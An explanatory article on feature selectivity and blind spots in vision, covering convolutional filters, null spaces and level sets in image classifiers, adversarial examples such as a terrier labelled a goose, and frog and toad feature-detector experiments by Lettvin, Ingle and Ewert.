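# Feature-selective perception and blind spots in learned vision systems

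## What it means for a visual system to be tuned to features

Feature-selective perception means that a visual system, whether an eye and a brain or a camera and a computer, responds strongly to some properties of a scene and weakly or not at all to others. As a result, it can miss objects that are in view. Much surveillance software, for instance, finds objects by background subtraction. It tallies the colours at each pixel over time, treats the most common one as background, and flags any other colour as a possible object. The software detects a car driving across a car park at once. After the car parks, its paint gradually becomes the most common colour at those pixels, and the software stops tracking it. As Senior, Tian and Lu point out in *Interactive Motion Analysis for Video Surveillance and Long Term Scene Monitoring*, the car is still there, and someone who asks for every car present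 at 3 p.m. needs it in the answer.

Tracking software is designed to ignore the steady part of the picture. A tracker that flagged every tree, kerb and change of light would be useless, but the rule that removes those also removes parked cars. A feature is any property of the input, such as an edge, a texture or a direction of motion, that a system computes and uses. Trained vision systems face the same trade-off with many features at once, and engineers don't pick most of those features by hand.

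### Filters, layers and training

An image reaches a computer as a grid of numbers, one brightness value per pixel (three values if the image is in colour). The basic operation on that grid is a filter, which is a small table of weights. The computer lays the table over a patch of the image, multiplies each pixel by the weight on top of it, and adds up the products:

r = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

A 3×3 filter with −1 down the left column, 0 down the middle and +1 down the right detects vertical edges that are darker on the left and brighter on the right. Its response is the sum of the pixel values multiplied by these weights, with black as 0 and white as 1. A patch that is black except for a white right-hand column gives 3. An evenly grey patch of any shade gives 0 because the positive and negative weights cancel, and a horizontal edge also gives 0. If the white column is on the left instead,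 the response is −3, but most networks then replace negative values with 0, so the final output is also 0.

*Convolutional Neural Networks*, a set of course notes from the US Naval Academy, gives the usual interpretation of such a sum, that a large response means the patch resembles the filter. This is right, except that the response also grows with contrast. A faint edge that matches the filter's shape exactly, rising from 0 to 0.2, scores only 0.6, while a strong diagonal edge that matches it roughly can score 2.

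Convolution slides a filter across the whole image to produce a map of where the filter's pattern occurs. Each later layer of filters works on the maps from the layer before it. The receptive field of a unit is the part of the image that can affect its response. For a nerve cell, it is the part of the visual field in which a stimulus changes the cell's firing. With 3×3 filters moved one pixel at a time, receptive fields are 3 pixels wide in the first layer, 5 in the second and 7 in the third. Later units can therefore respond to larger and more complicated patterns built from the earlier ones. The brain has a broadly similar progression. *Deep Gated Hebbian Predictive Coding Accounts for Emergence of Complex Neural Response*, which models the visual cortex, describes cells in the first visual area of the cortex as responding to edges at particular angles, cells in a middle area to features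 such as textures and colours, and cells in the inferior temporal cortex to particular faces or other objects.

Training sets the weights. In the standard account by LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), a program runs labelled examples through the network and computes the error, a single number that measures the distance between the network's output scores and the desired ones. For each weight, it then calculates how much a tiny increase would raise or lower the error, and moves the weight in the direction that lowers the error. A typical network of the time might have had hundreds of millions of weights and been trained on as many examples. The procedure does not specify filters for edges or wheels, but they appear if they help to lower the error.

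Training with labels is the simplest case, but many leading encoders learn without them. An encoder is the part of a model that turns an image into numbers for the rest of the model to use. *DINOv3* (2025) presents an encoder that learns from images alone, and compares it with similar encoders and with ones that learn by matching images to text. Several of these models are vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and pass information between them instead of sliding filters over the whole image. Their first step is still a weighted sum over the pixels of each patch, and training still adjusts the weights to reduce an error, but the error is defined differently than in training with labels.

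### Selectivity, invariance and two ways to go wrong

Selectivity is how much a response depends on the presence of a particular feature. A feature detector is a nerve cell or network unit that is highly selective for one kind of pattern. The idea owes much to recordings from frog retinas. Selectivity comes in degrees. *Deep Gated Hebbian Predictive Coding Accounts for Emergence of Complex Neural Response* scores each unit in its model by the kurtosis of its responses to all the images, which is high when a few images produce very strong responses and most produce little. Units at every level of that model responded strongly to a few images and progressively less to many others, with no sharp cutoff.

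Invariance means that a response stays the same while something in the input changes. The edge filter above is selective for a vertical edge and also invariant to brightness, in the sense that adding the same amount of light to every pixel doesn't change its response.

*Selective IT neurons are selective along many dimensions* reports that, in recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys, the more selective neurons also better kept their preferences among shapes when the shapes changed in size, position or orientation. This is a looser test than strict invariance, since a neuron's firing can drop when a shape shrinks as long as the same shape still produces the strongest response. Still, the result rules out a simple picture in which a visual system gains tolerance by giving up selectivity.

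When a vision system's invariances do not match its task, it can respond too little to changes that matter (under-sensitivity) or too much to changes that do not (over-sensitivity). Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) argued in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* that deep networks have both problems at once.

A vision system can miss an object through under-sensitivity or over-sensitivity. In *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023) altered a photograph of a goose in small steps towards a photograph of a Scottish terrier, choosing each step so that the network's confidence in "goose" stayed high. The final image looks like a terrier to a person, but the network, a widely used classifier called ResNet-50, was under-sensitive to the changes and still labelled it a goose with very high confidence. Over-sensitivity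 can also make a network miss the dog, because changing the pixels of a correctly labelled terrier photograph by amounts too small for a person to notice can change the label.

A single misclassified image can show both under-sensitivity and over-sensitivity. Suppose a classifier labels a picture of a dog as a goose. If we compare the picture with one of a real goose, the classifier is under-sensitive, because it gives the same label to different content. If we compare it with a nearly identical dog picture that the classifier gets right, the classifier is over-sensitive, because its label changed when the content did not. The two terms therefore describe comparisons between inputs, as Jacobsen and colleagues make explicit in their definitions, which differ mainly in the choice of reference image. The distinction still matters because a remedy for one can worsen the other. Tramèr, Behrmann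 and colleagues (2020) found in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that defences against small meaningless changes made models worse at registering small changes that altered what the picture showed.

### When misses add up to a blind spot

A blind spot is a describable class of task-relevant stimuli that a system systematically fails to detect, recognise or act on. (The blind spot in the retina, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, is unrelated.) *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), a study of how well people can make sense of such classes, gives its participants the example of a classifier that does badly on "tennis rackets without people".

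Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, put the idea into symbols. For a classifier f, a dataset D and a measure of performance p, a blind spot is a set of images Ψ within D, united by a concept that people can understand, for which

p(f, Ψ) ≪ p(f, D∖Ψ),

that is, performance inside the set is far below performance outside it. The requirement of a common concept does real work. Anyone can collect a classifier's mistakes into a pile and announce that accuracy on the pile is zero. Plumb and colleagues give the case of a classifier that is right on 90% of images of zebras with people: a search method that returned only the other 10% would suggest, wrongly, that the classifier always fails on zebras with people. Balasubramanian and colleagues use the term more loosely, for single images such as the terrier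 labelled a goose. Those are failures of sensitivity, but they become a blind spot in the stricter sense only if some description picks out the images on which the network will fail.

*Errors in visual search* (Li, Hulleman and Wolfe, 2024) distinguishes human searchers' stochastic errors, which occur at random, from their deterministic ones, which occur whenever a target appears in a specific place in a particular scene. A network with fixed weights normally gives the same output for the same image, so almost all of its errors are deterministic in this sense. Repeated failure on one image is therefore not enough to show a blind spot, and it is more useful to test whether the failure extends to new images of the same kind.

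A vision network can have high average accuracy and still fail almost completely on one kind of picture. Plumb and colleagues showed this by creating blind spots on purpose. They generated pictures of simple shapes and trained networks to report whether a square was present, but gave wrong labels to the training pictures in chosen classes, such as those with both a square and a circle. The networks reached about 99% accuracy outside these classes and close to zero inside them. If such a class made up 2% of all pictures, overall accuracy would still be about 97%. The researchers used wrong labels because that was the most reliable way to create a blind spot, so the experiment does not show how blind spots usually arise.

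### Where an object can drop out

Between the scene and the answer there are four stages at which a system can lose an object.

1. Not sensed. The sensor gives no signal for the object. An event camera, whose pixels report only changes in brightness, has no output for a static scene, and *LiteEvent-AE* (2026) describes the consequence: if both the camera and the object stay still, the object effectively vanishes. Some models carry a memory of earlier signals to make up for this.
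2. Sensed but not encoded. The pixels contain the object, but the encoder produces the same numbers, or nearly the same, with it and without it. A network made only of the vertical-edge filter above would lose a horizontal edge here.
3. Encoded but misread or rejected by the decision rule. The internal numbers do carry the object, but the rule that turns them into a decision gives it the wrong label or throws it out. The parked car belongs here. The camera records it and the background model even stores its colours, and then the rule that the commonest colour is background discards it.
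4. Available but not reported. The system has what it needs to give the right answer, and its output leaves the object out. A vision-language model, which takes images or video with text and answers in text, can fail in this way, as can a radiologist who identifies a tumour and does not pass the finding on.

Radiologists classify their own errors in a similar way. In *The ins and outs of errors in oncology imaging*, Iannessi, Beaumont and colleagues (2024) divide them into errors of data, detection, characterisation (seeing a finding but misjudging its significance) and communication. They regroup a 2014 classification to get about 16% for data, 70% for detection, 13% for characterisation and none for communication. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* similarly attributes 60–80% of errors to failures to notice a visible abnormality. The figure for communication is less certain, because the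 same article describes a 1992 review of 182 cases in which poor communication accounted for a few.

The match with machines is loose. Data errors in radiology include a missing patient history, which has no counterpart in a camera. More importantly, a radiologist's miss alone does not show whether the visual system never encoded the tumour or encoded it and dismissed it. Researchers can check this in an artificial network by recording its internal numbers, so it makes sense to treat the second and third stages separately.

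### Thresholds, misses and false alarms

The most common decision rule is a threshold. A detector computes a score for each part of an image and reports an object wherever the score exceeds the threshold. It can fail to respond to something present, which is called a miss, or respond to something absent, which is called a false alarm.

Suppose a pedestrian detector gives each image patch a score. Scores for patches with a pedestrian follow a bell curve centred on 2, and scores for patches without one follow a bell curve centred on 0, both with a standard deviation of 1. The curves overlap, so any threshold will misclassify some patches.

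| Threshold | Misses per 1,000 patches with a pedestrian | False alarms per 1,000 patches without one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 159 | 159 |
| 2 | 500 | 23 |

Raising the threshold from 1 to 2 removes most of the false alarms and triples the misses. The encoder is the same in both rows. Only better separation between the curves would reduce both errors. With centres 3 apart and a threshold halfway between them, each figure falls to 67.

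The best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does and how rare the object is. Iannessi and colleagues describe the choice in cancer imaging as one between missed cancers and needless invasive procedures. If only one patch in a hundred contains a pedestrian, the lower threshold gives nearly nineteen false alarms for every correct detection, and the higher one gives between four and five. Designers of a system that brakes or sounds an alarm therefore have reason to prefer the higher threshold, even though it misses more pedestrians.

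The misses in the table fall more or less at random among pedestrians. If the scores for one group, such as people crouching, centred on 0.5 instead of 2, the detector would have a blind spot for that group. It would miss 69% of them at a threshold of 1, compared with 16% of everyone else, and 93% at a threshold of 2. Lowering the threshold would shrink the blind spot but cause many more false alarms. If their scores centred on 0, exactly like those of an empty street, no threshold on that score could help. Either the encoder lost the information about crouching people, or it kept the information but the score doesn't depend on that part of the encoding. Checking the encoder's output would show which.

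## Feature detectors in frogs and toads

Checking an encoder's output is easy in a computer and hard in an animal, but recording from a frog's optic nerve comes close. The nerve carries the eye's signals to the brain, and a fine electrode can pick up the impulses of one fibre at a time. In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959) used such recordings to argue that the frog's retina already picks out particular patterns, such as edges and small dark objects. The theoretical biologist Jack Cowan credits the paper with bringing the concept of feature detectors into sensory physiology. The paper also contains the much-repeated claim that a frog will starve to death among food that does not move. If this is true, frogs have a blind spot for motionless flies, and the recordings can help show at which stage of visual processing information about the fly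 is lost.

### Magnets in a dome

Earlier researchers had tested the frog's optic nerve with small spots of light. Some fibres fired when a spot appeared, some when it disappeared, and some at both times. These results suggested that the nerve would become fairly silent after a while if the scene did not change. But Lettvin and colleagues suspected that the test was misleading, because a spot of light is not much like anything a frog eats or flees from.

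The experimenters worked with leopard frogs. They made a small opening in the bone to reach either the optic nerve or the tectum, the part of the midbrain where most of the nerve's fibres end. Each frog lay on a cork platform under a moist cloth, a position in which frogs keep still. Its eye faced an aluminium dome 14 inches (36 cm) across, with a matt grey inner surface. The experimenters put dark discs, squares and other objects on the inside, each attached to a small magnet, and moved them by sliding a larger magnet over the outside by hand. Vision researchers measure the size of such objects by the angle they take up at the eye. One degree on this dome was about 3 mm, roughly the size of a fly.

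For each fibre, the team looked for what made it fire most (its selectivity) and what they could change without altering the response (its invariances). The four researchers did much of this by listening to the impulses, and made recordings only to illustrate their papers, as they explained in *Two Remarks on the Visual System of the Frog* (1961). As a result, the work describes in detail what does and doesn't excite a fibre but reports few firing rates.

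### The classes of fibre

Four classes covered almost all the fibres.

Sustained contrast detectors have receptive fields 2 to 4 degrees wide. They fire when a sharp edge moves into the field and keep firing after the edge stops. The edge can belong to an object of any size or shape, lighter or darker than the background. Darkness interrupts the firing, which resumes when the light returns. Switching the lights on or off has no effect when there is no edge in the field.

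The team found convexity detectors the most remarkable. These respond to a small dark object, 3 degrees wide or less, that moves into the field, and they too keep firing if it stops there. They do not respond to a straight edge. An 8-degree dark square moved through a 7-degree field produced no response when an edge led, but a good response when a corner led. Objects lighter than the background had almost no effect unless they cast a shadow. A tenth of a second of darkness ended the response to a stopped object, and the response did not return until the object moved again.

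For the convexity detectors to respond, an object must also move relative to its background. When the experimenters waved a colour photograph of grass and flowers in front of the frog, the detectors did not respond. They responded strongly when a fly-sized object moved across the photograph, but not when the experimenters fixed the object to the photograph and moved both together.

Moving-edge detectors have larger fields, around 7 to 12 degrees wide. They respond to any visible moving edge, more strongly if it moves faster, and stop firing when it stops. A sudden change in room lighting also produces an impulse or two.

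Dimming detectors have receptive fields of about 15 degrees and respond to a fall in light anywhere in the field, most strongly at its centre. Edges do not affect the response, and turning the light back on stops it.

A few other fibres each responded to a wide area and fired faster the darker it was. The first two classes made up about 97% of the nerve's fibres, so most fibres can keep firing in response to an object that has stopped moving.

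Lettvin and colleagues admitted that they were tempted to call the convexity detectors "bug perceivers". In 1964, Barlow, Hill and Levick, who studied the rabbit's retina, agreed with many of the team's ideas but wrote, "we do not feel happy with the names they give their units" (quoted in Improbable Research's *Other-name calling by scientists*, 2014). "Convexity detector" summarises which of the tested stimuli worked best, while "bug perceiver" adds a claim about what the frog does with the signal, which recordings from a frog lying under a wet cloth can't establish. The classes also blend into each other. Some convexity detectors responded well to very slightly curved edges, and others were hard to keep firing with any object.

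### The starving frog

The remark about starvation comes from a short sketch of frog behavior in the paper's introduction. Lettvin and colleagues cite no study for it and describe no feeding experiment. They also hedge in the preceding sentence, writing that the frog seems not to see the stationary detail around it, or at least not to be concerned with it. They do not say whether the frog fails to see a motionless fly or sees it but is not concerned with it.

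A later review, *Evolutionary aspects of self- and world consciousness in vertebrates*, credits the team with showing that frogs can see only moving objects. Alcorn and Thompson (2010), in *Inf1 CG, VMA lecture 3*, taught students that a frog is physically incapable of perceiving a small still object as possible food unless it has just stopped moving. They also quote a milder line from the team's longer 1960 paper, that to a frog a form without movement seems "behaviorally meaningless". Heeger (2003), in *Perception Lecture Notes*, presents the remark as background on frog behaviour, as the original paper does.

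The recordings count against the claim that frogs see only moving objects. A sustained contrast detector fires in response to a stationary edge, even one the frog has never seen move. In an experiment described in 1961, Lettvin and colleagues brought an edge into the field in total darkness and then switched on the light. After a short delay, the fibre began to fire and kept firing. These fibres responded to targets as small as a twentieth of a degree, so a fly one degree wide is well above the minimum size. Switching on a light is itself a change, however, and the test doesn't show how long the firing would last if both fly and frog stayed still.

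A contrast detector, however, responds similarly to the outline of a fly, a pebble or a blade of grass. Of the four classes, only the convexity detectors single out a small dark object from its surroundings, and they respond only after it moves. A fly that settled before the frog arrived would not trigger them. Turning to look around would not help the frog much, because the images of the fly and the grass would shift together, as they did when the experimenters fixed the object to the photograph. But without background texture for comparison, toads can't tell a moving object from a still one whose image shifts because they themselves are moving, and they will try to catch either.

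### Prey that moves and then stops

Lettvin and colleagues wrote in the introduction to their 1959 paper that a frog remembers a moving thing as long as it stays in view and nothing distracts the frog. A fly that lands in front of a frog is therefore a different case from one that was there all along. They offer no behavioural experiment to support this, but their recordings are consistent with it. The convexity detectors keep firing after a moving object stops, at least until a shadow passes.

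The 1961 paper describes something similar in cells deeper in the tectum, which the team named sameness neurons. Each of these responds to objects almost anywhere in view. When the experimenters brought a dark object 1 or 2 degrees wide into an empty grey dome, the cell suddenly began firing at some point along the object's path. From then on, every small jerk of the object produced a burst of impulses, with low background firing in between. If the object stayed still for about two minutes, the background firing died away. The experimenters could then move the object slowly for a while without any response. A moment of darkness also erased the cell's memory of a stationary object.

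When a fly stops moving, its trace can last in the frog's brain for a minute or two unless something interrupts it. The team examined well over a hundred cells in the tectum but called their descriptions provisional. None of these frogs was free to strike, so the recordings don't show whether a hungry frog loses interest after the same amount of time.

A toad that has started an attack finishes it even if the prey disappears. Ewert (1974), in *The Neural Basis of Visually Guided Behavior*, removed a dummy prey just as a toad had turned to face it, and the toad still snapped, gulped and wiped its mouth. Freezing at that moment would presumably not save a fly. Movement doesn't always trigger an attack. Wang and Ewert describe how toads and frogs soon stop responding to real prey that keeps moving in one place, but respond again when the same prey moves somewhere else.

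### Ingle's rewired frogs

Frogs can see some stationary objects, which helps them avoid collisions. Ingle (1973), in *Two Visual Systems in the Frog*, showed that they can locate stationary barriers, and that they do so with a different part of the brain from the one that directs them to prey.

The optic nerve fibres from each of a frog's eyes normally cross to the opposite side of the brain, where they form a map of the visual scene in the tectum. Ingle removed the tectum on one side. The cut fibres grew back into the remaining tectum, which was on the same side as their own eye and already held the other eye's map. When food or a threat moved in front of the affected eye, the frogs responded in the mirror-image direction, so prey on the right, for example, would send a frog to the left. Yet the same frogs located stationary barriers correctly.

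A single visual system with a single map could not easily produce both results. Ingle concluded that the tectum and the thalamus, another brain region that receives fibres from the eye, can apparently work independently. The review that credits Lettvin's team with showing that frogs see only moving objects also describes this second pathway, which makes the claim about moving objects hard to accept as written.

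Ingle's result disproves a general blindness to stationary objects, but it doesn't show whether the animals can see a stationary fly. A barrier is much bigger than a fly, and an animal could detect large stationary objects while missing small ones.

### Ewert's bars

Ewert chose toads because frogs' motivation changed too quickly for repeated behavioural tests. Each toad sat in a cylindrical glass compartment while a piece of black cardboard circled it 7 cm away, against a white background. A toad that takes the cardboard for prey keeps turning to face it, so Ewert counted turns per minute.

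Among squares, toads preferred those 4 to 8 degrees on a side, or 5 to 10 mm, and turned away from those larger than 30 degrees. Ewert then stretched a 2-degree square, barely big enough to attract a toad, into a bar. Lengthening it in the direction of movement, so that it resembled a crawling worm, made toads turn toward it more, up to a limit, while lengthening it across the direction of movement made them turn toward it less. The toads' choice thus depended on how the object's shape lined up with its motion, as well as on its size and movement. The 1959 introduction had claimed that only size and movement mattered to frogs.

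Ewert also used the same shapes while recording from the retinal cells whose fibres form the optic nerve. Each cell had a central region in which a moving object excited it, surrounded by a region that inhibited it. The central regions were about 4, 8 or 12 to 15 degrees wide, depending on the class of cell.

| Change to a small moving square | Retinal cells | Toad's turning towards it |
|---|---|---|
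| Lengthen along the direction of movement | No change | Rises to a limit |
| Lengthen across the direction of movement | Firing rises until the bar fills the central region, then falls | Falls |
| Enlarge the whole square | Same as for a bar of equal height | Highest at 4 to 8 degrees; avoidance above 30 |

A retinal cell responded almost identically to a tall thin bar and a square of the same height, although the toad pursued the square and ignored the bar. Ewert concluded that the toad's retina has no worm detectors and that the brain must distinguish the two shapes.

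Ewert found cells in the toad's tectum that fired most to worm-like bars and less when the bar extended across its direction of movement. Part of this selectivity came from inhibition. Electrical stimulation of the thalamus suppressed these cells' responses to moving objects. When Ewert removed the thalamus and the neighbouring pretectal region, the cells responded strongly to tall bars as well, and the toads turned towards every moving object, including ones that would normally frighten them. Intact toads therefore ignored the tall bar because their brains suppressed the response to it, even though their eyes signalled it.

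Stationary objects usually produced neither prey catching nor avoidance. But Ewert found cells in the thalamus, with receptive fields of about 45 degrees, that responded to large stationary objects, which fits Ingle's work on barriers. Ewert describes the effect of removing the thalamus only for moving objects, so the operation doesn't show that inhibition keeps a toad from eating a still fly.

The toad's retina may also contribute to some misses. In summer, toads respond better to white prey on black than to black prey on white, and in autumn and winter the preference reverses. Ewert found a matching seasonal shift in one class of retinal cell. He speculated that the winter tuning poorly matches how real prey contrasts with its background, making prey harder to see just as toads stop hunting.

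### Where the motionless fly is lost

A frog's sustained contrast detectors keep firing in response to a stationary edge, so its rods and cones must still signal objects that don't move. The two main explanations for why a frog ignores a motionless fly are therefore that later stages of its visual system fail to encode the fly, or that they encode it but the frog doesn't treat it as food.

The argument that the frog fails to encode a motionless fly rests on the cells that respond specifically to small objects. The convexity detectors don't respond to a fly that has never moved, and the sameness neurons stop firing about two minutes after a fly stops moving. Only the contrast detectors keep firing. Their firing would clearly differ with and without the fly on bare mud, but the fly might change it little in grass, where many receptive fields already contain sharp edges. A person can look straight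 at a well-camouflaged moth and honestly say that they don't see it, and the frog may be in a similar position.

A frog's contrast detectors respond to stationary edges and to targets much smaller than a fly, so in at least some settings the optic nerve carries information about a stationary fly. Frogs also use information about stationary objects when they deal with barriers. Ewert's experiments with tall bars show that a toad's brain can receive a clear signal about an object without the toad treating it as prey.

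The frog's failure to respond to a still fly most likely arises at the third of the four stages. The eye encodes the fly's outline, but the rule that selects prey gives it no weight because it hasn't moved. This explanation fits the recordings better than the claim that the frog cannot see the fly, but it is an inference, since Lettvin's team did not measure the feeding rule. The answer is less certain for toads. Ewert reports that the sustained contrast detectors found in frogs had not been found in toads, so the toad's retina might not signal a small still object to the brain. Lettvin and colleagues warned in 1961 that their findings applied only to the frog, and not even to other amphibians.

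Feeding tests alone cannot show whether a frog fails to see a motionless fly or sees it but doesn't recognise it as food, because the frog sits still in both cases. A better test would give a small motionless object another role, such as a landmark or an obstacle, and check whether the frog's behaviour depends on it. Ingle's experiments with barriers did this for large objects.

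## Why every selective system ignores some differences

Finding out what a frog overlooks takes careful experiments, but for a set of linear filters it takes only arithmetic. Consider an image of three pixels and two filters, (1, −1, 0) and (0, 1, −1), each of which subtracts a pixel from its left-hand neighbour. Their responses to the image (10, 12, 15) are

10 − 12 = −2 and 12 − 15 = −3,

and their responses to the much brighter image (110, 112, 115) are

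110 − 112 = −2 and 112 − 115 = −3.

Any later stage that receives only these two numbers will treat the images alike, no matter how large it is or how long it is trained. The images differ by (100, 100, 100), and these filters, like the vertical-edge filter, do not respond when every pixel changes by the same amount.

### The null space

Mathematicians call the set of changes that have no effect the null space. Write k filters as the rows of a table W with n columns, one for each pixel, so that the responses to an image x are Wx. A change v is in the null space if Wv = 0, and then for every image

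W(x + v) = Wx + Wv = Wx.

The dimension of the null space is n minus the number of linearly independent filters. With k filters, where k is smaller than n, an image can change in at least n − k independent directions without affecting any filter's response. In the example, there is 3 − 2 = 1 such direction. Adding a third filter may not remove it. The filter (1, 0, −1) gives −5 for both images, which is the sum of the first two responses, so three filters on three pixels can still ignore overall brightness.

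A filter can also respond to brightness too weakly to be useful. Adding (0.001, 0.001, 0.001) to the filter's weights removes the null space, but brightening the image by 100 changes the new response by only 0.3, which a little noise could hide. Balasubramanian and colleagues describe this with the ratio between a system's largest and smallest responses to changes of equal size. When the ratio is high, increasing all the weights makes the system over-sensitive in some directions, and decreasing them makes it under-sensitive in others.

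Large networks can have a null space too. Liu, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Approximate Nullspace Augmented Finetuning for Robust Vision Transformers*, measured it in the first layer of several vision transformers. One model cuts images into patches of 32×32 pixels. Each patch contains 3,072 numbers (three colours per pixel), which the first layer reduces to 768, so it ignores 2,304 directions in every patch. A model with 16×16 patches and the same number of outputs ignores only two, and a larger one ignores none. The rest of the network never receives what the first layer drops, so when the researchers added noise made from the ignored directions to a photograph, the model's predictions did not change.

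The ignored part of an image can contain nearly everything a person sees in it. Li and Short (2024), in *Null Space Properties of Neural Networks with Applications to Image Steganography*, trained a network to classify handwritten digits of 28×28 pixels, or 784 numbers. Its first layer had 32 units, which left a null space of 752 dimensions, yet it classified 99.79% of its training images correctly. Li and Short then combined the part of one digit's image that the network ignores with a faint version of the part of another's that it uses. The result looked like the first digit to a person, but the network classified it with high confidence as the second.

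In a convolutional network, a single 3×3 filter that slides over a 28×28 image without going past the edge gives 26×26 responses, so on its own it ignores 784 − 676 = 108 independent directions of change in the image. But a layer has several filters, and it ignores a change only if every filter does. Li and Short point out that with six filters there is probably no such change.

### Level sets

There may therefore be no change that a convolutional network like ResNet-50 ignores in every image, but ResNet-50 still labelled an altered picture of a terrier a goose. This can happen because a nonlinear network ignores different changes in different images. Suppose a network applies the filter (1, −1, 0) and then replaces negative values with 0. Lowering the first pixel of (10, 12, 15) from 10 to 5 has no effect, because the output is 0 both times. Lowering the first pixel of (20, 12, 15) by the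 same amount, from 20 to 15, changes the output from 8 to 3.

For nonlinear networks, researchers therefore study level sets, which are sets of all the inputs that receive the same output. If f(x) is a network's confidence that image x shows a goose, the level set for 0.99 is every image with f(x) = 0.99. Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that a level set of a smooth function with one output has one dimension fewer than the input, as long as the function's gradient isn't zero anywhere on the set. ResNet-50 takes 224×224 colour images, which consist of 150,528 numbers, so under this condition the goose level set has 150,527 dimensions.

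Even a perfect goose detector would have level sets just as large, because geese can look different in endless ways. A large level set is a problem only if it also contains pictures of things other than geese.

### Level Set Traversal

Balasubramanian and colleagues wrote an algorithm, Level Set Traversal, to look for such pictures. It uses the gradient, which lists how much a tiny increase in each input number would change the network's error. The algorithm makes small changes perpendicular to the gradient, because these leave the error, and so the confidence, almost unchanged. Attacks that try to flip a label mostly move along the gradient instead.

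The algorithm starts with a source image, such as a goose, and a target image, such as a terrier. It then repeats these steps:

1. Subtract the current image from the target to get the difference Δx.
2. Compute the gradient g of the error for the label "goose" at the current image.
3. Remove the part of Δx that lies along g, which leaves Δx − g(g·Δx)/‖g‖².
4. Move the image by 1% of what remains.
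5. Add a small correction against the gradient, at most 0.002 per pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1, to restore any confidence lost because the level set curves.
6. Stop if confidence in "goose" has fallen more than 0.2 below its starting value. Otherwise keep the new image and continue, for up to 400 rounds.

In a test on 500 photographs with an ordinary ResNet-50, the typical pixel difference from the target was 0.141 after 100 rounds and 0.008 after 400. Over those 300 rounds, an image moving straight to the target, closing 1% of the remaining difference each round, would have gone from 0.141 to about 0.007. Keeping the goose label therefore barely slowed the search, as expected when only one direction in 150,528 is ruled out at each step. The correction was still essential, since the search ended at 0.093 without it.

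The main experiment paired each of about 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, with five targets. The researchers tested ordinary and adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 and a vision transformer called DeiT-S. The adversarially trained versions had learned from deliberately altered images to resist small changes. The researchers also measured confidence in the source label for mixtures of images along the straight line from the source to each final image and across the triangle between the source and two final images.

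| Network | Confidence on source | Average along lines | Average over triangles | Pixel difference from target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.56 | 0.008 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.029 |
| DeiT-S | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.011 |
| DeiT-S, adversarially trained | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.046 |

Ordinary attacks can already alter a terrier photograph slightly so that a network calls it a goose. The new finding is that a straight line of high-confidence images can connect a goose photograph, the source, to the altered terrier. When the researchers mixed the source with the result of an ordinary attack, confidence dropped to nearly zero partway, but it stayed high throughout when they used their own final images. They describe the level sets as star-like, with the source at the centre and an arm reaching towards seemingly any picture of any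 other class. The arms end abruptly, with confidence collapsing even slightly past the final image, and the untouched terrier photograph lies outside the goose region.

Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude that adversarial training makes under-sensitivity worse. For ResNet-50, it raises average confidence over the triangles from 0.56 to 0.83. Part of this rise could be because the search stopped further from its targets in the adversarially trained network, and mixtures of less altered images look more like the source. But when the researchers stopped the search early on the ordinary ResNet-50, its triangle average was 0.70 at a pixel difference of 0.052 and 0.61 at 0.019. By interpolation, it would be around 0.64 at 0.029, still far below 0.83. The result for DeiT-S is mixed. Its triangle average falls with adversarial training, and its final images contain visible traces of the source.

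Later work raises doubts about how much the star shape reveals about training. In *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues (2024) also found that nearly straight paths generally connect images with similar predictions in trained networks. They conjecture that these paths are a geometric effect of high-dimensional spaces and exist even in untrained networks. If so, the connections are not evidence of a particular fault in what a network has learned, although the images at the ends of the arms are still misclassified.

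*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (Tausani, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) uses a method called Stretch-and-Squeeze, which searches without a target. It starts from an image that strongly excites a chosen unit and looks for images as different from it as possible that excite the unit about equally. A network trained on naturalistic images generates the candidates, which keeps the search away from arbitrary pixel patterns. The method needs no gradients, so it could also work on living neurons. In ResNet-50, the images that differed most in their pixels mainly had different brightness and contrast, while those that differed most in the network's middle and late layers mainly had different texture and pose. The new images only approximately matched the original's effect on the unit. In a test on 77 units of an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the unit's response fell by 34% on average. A recogniser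 ought to tolerate changes in brightness and pose, so these images are milder examples of what networks ignore than geese that look like terriers.

### When a network is too invariant

Level Set Traversal uses only the final confidence, so it can't show whether the network lost the terrier during encoding or encoded it and gave it no weight. Jacobsen and colleagues could tell because they built a network that loses no information before its last step. The network turns an image into a list of as many numbers as the image has, and running it backwards recovers the image exactly. The first entries are the class scores, and the decision uses only those. On ImageNet, the network's top choice was wrong 29.5% of the time, about as often as two standard networks of the period.

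The researchers combined the class scores from one image with all the other output entries from a second image, then ran the network backwards. The resulting picture looked like the second image but had exactly the same scores as the first. They could combine practically any content with any set of scores. The full output still contained all the information about that content, and a separate classifier trained on the unused entries outperformed the network's own scores. This is a failure of the decision rule, one of the four stages at which a system can lose an object.

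Encoders can lose the difference as well. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) adjusted the pixels of one image until the second-to-last layer of an ordinary ResNet-50 produced nearly the same output as it did for a very different image. The adjusted image still looked like the original. *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers* (2024) reports similar pairs for vision transformers, and a model called ImageBind put images with similar encodings in the same class whatever they showed. A decision rule that uses such an encoder's output would struggle to separate these images.

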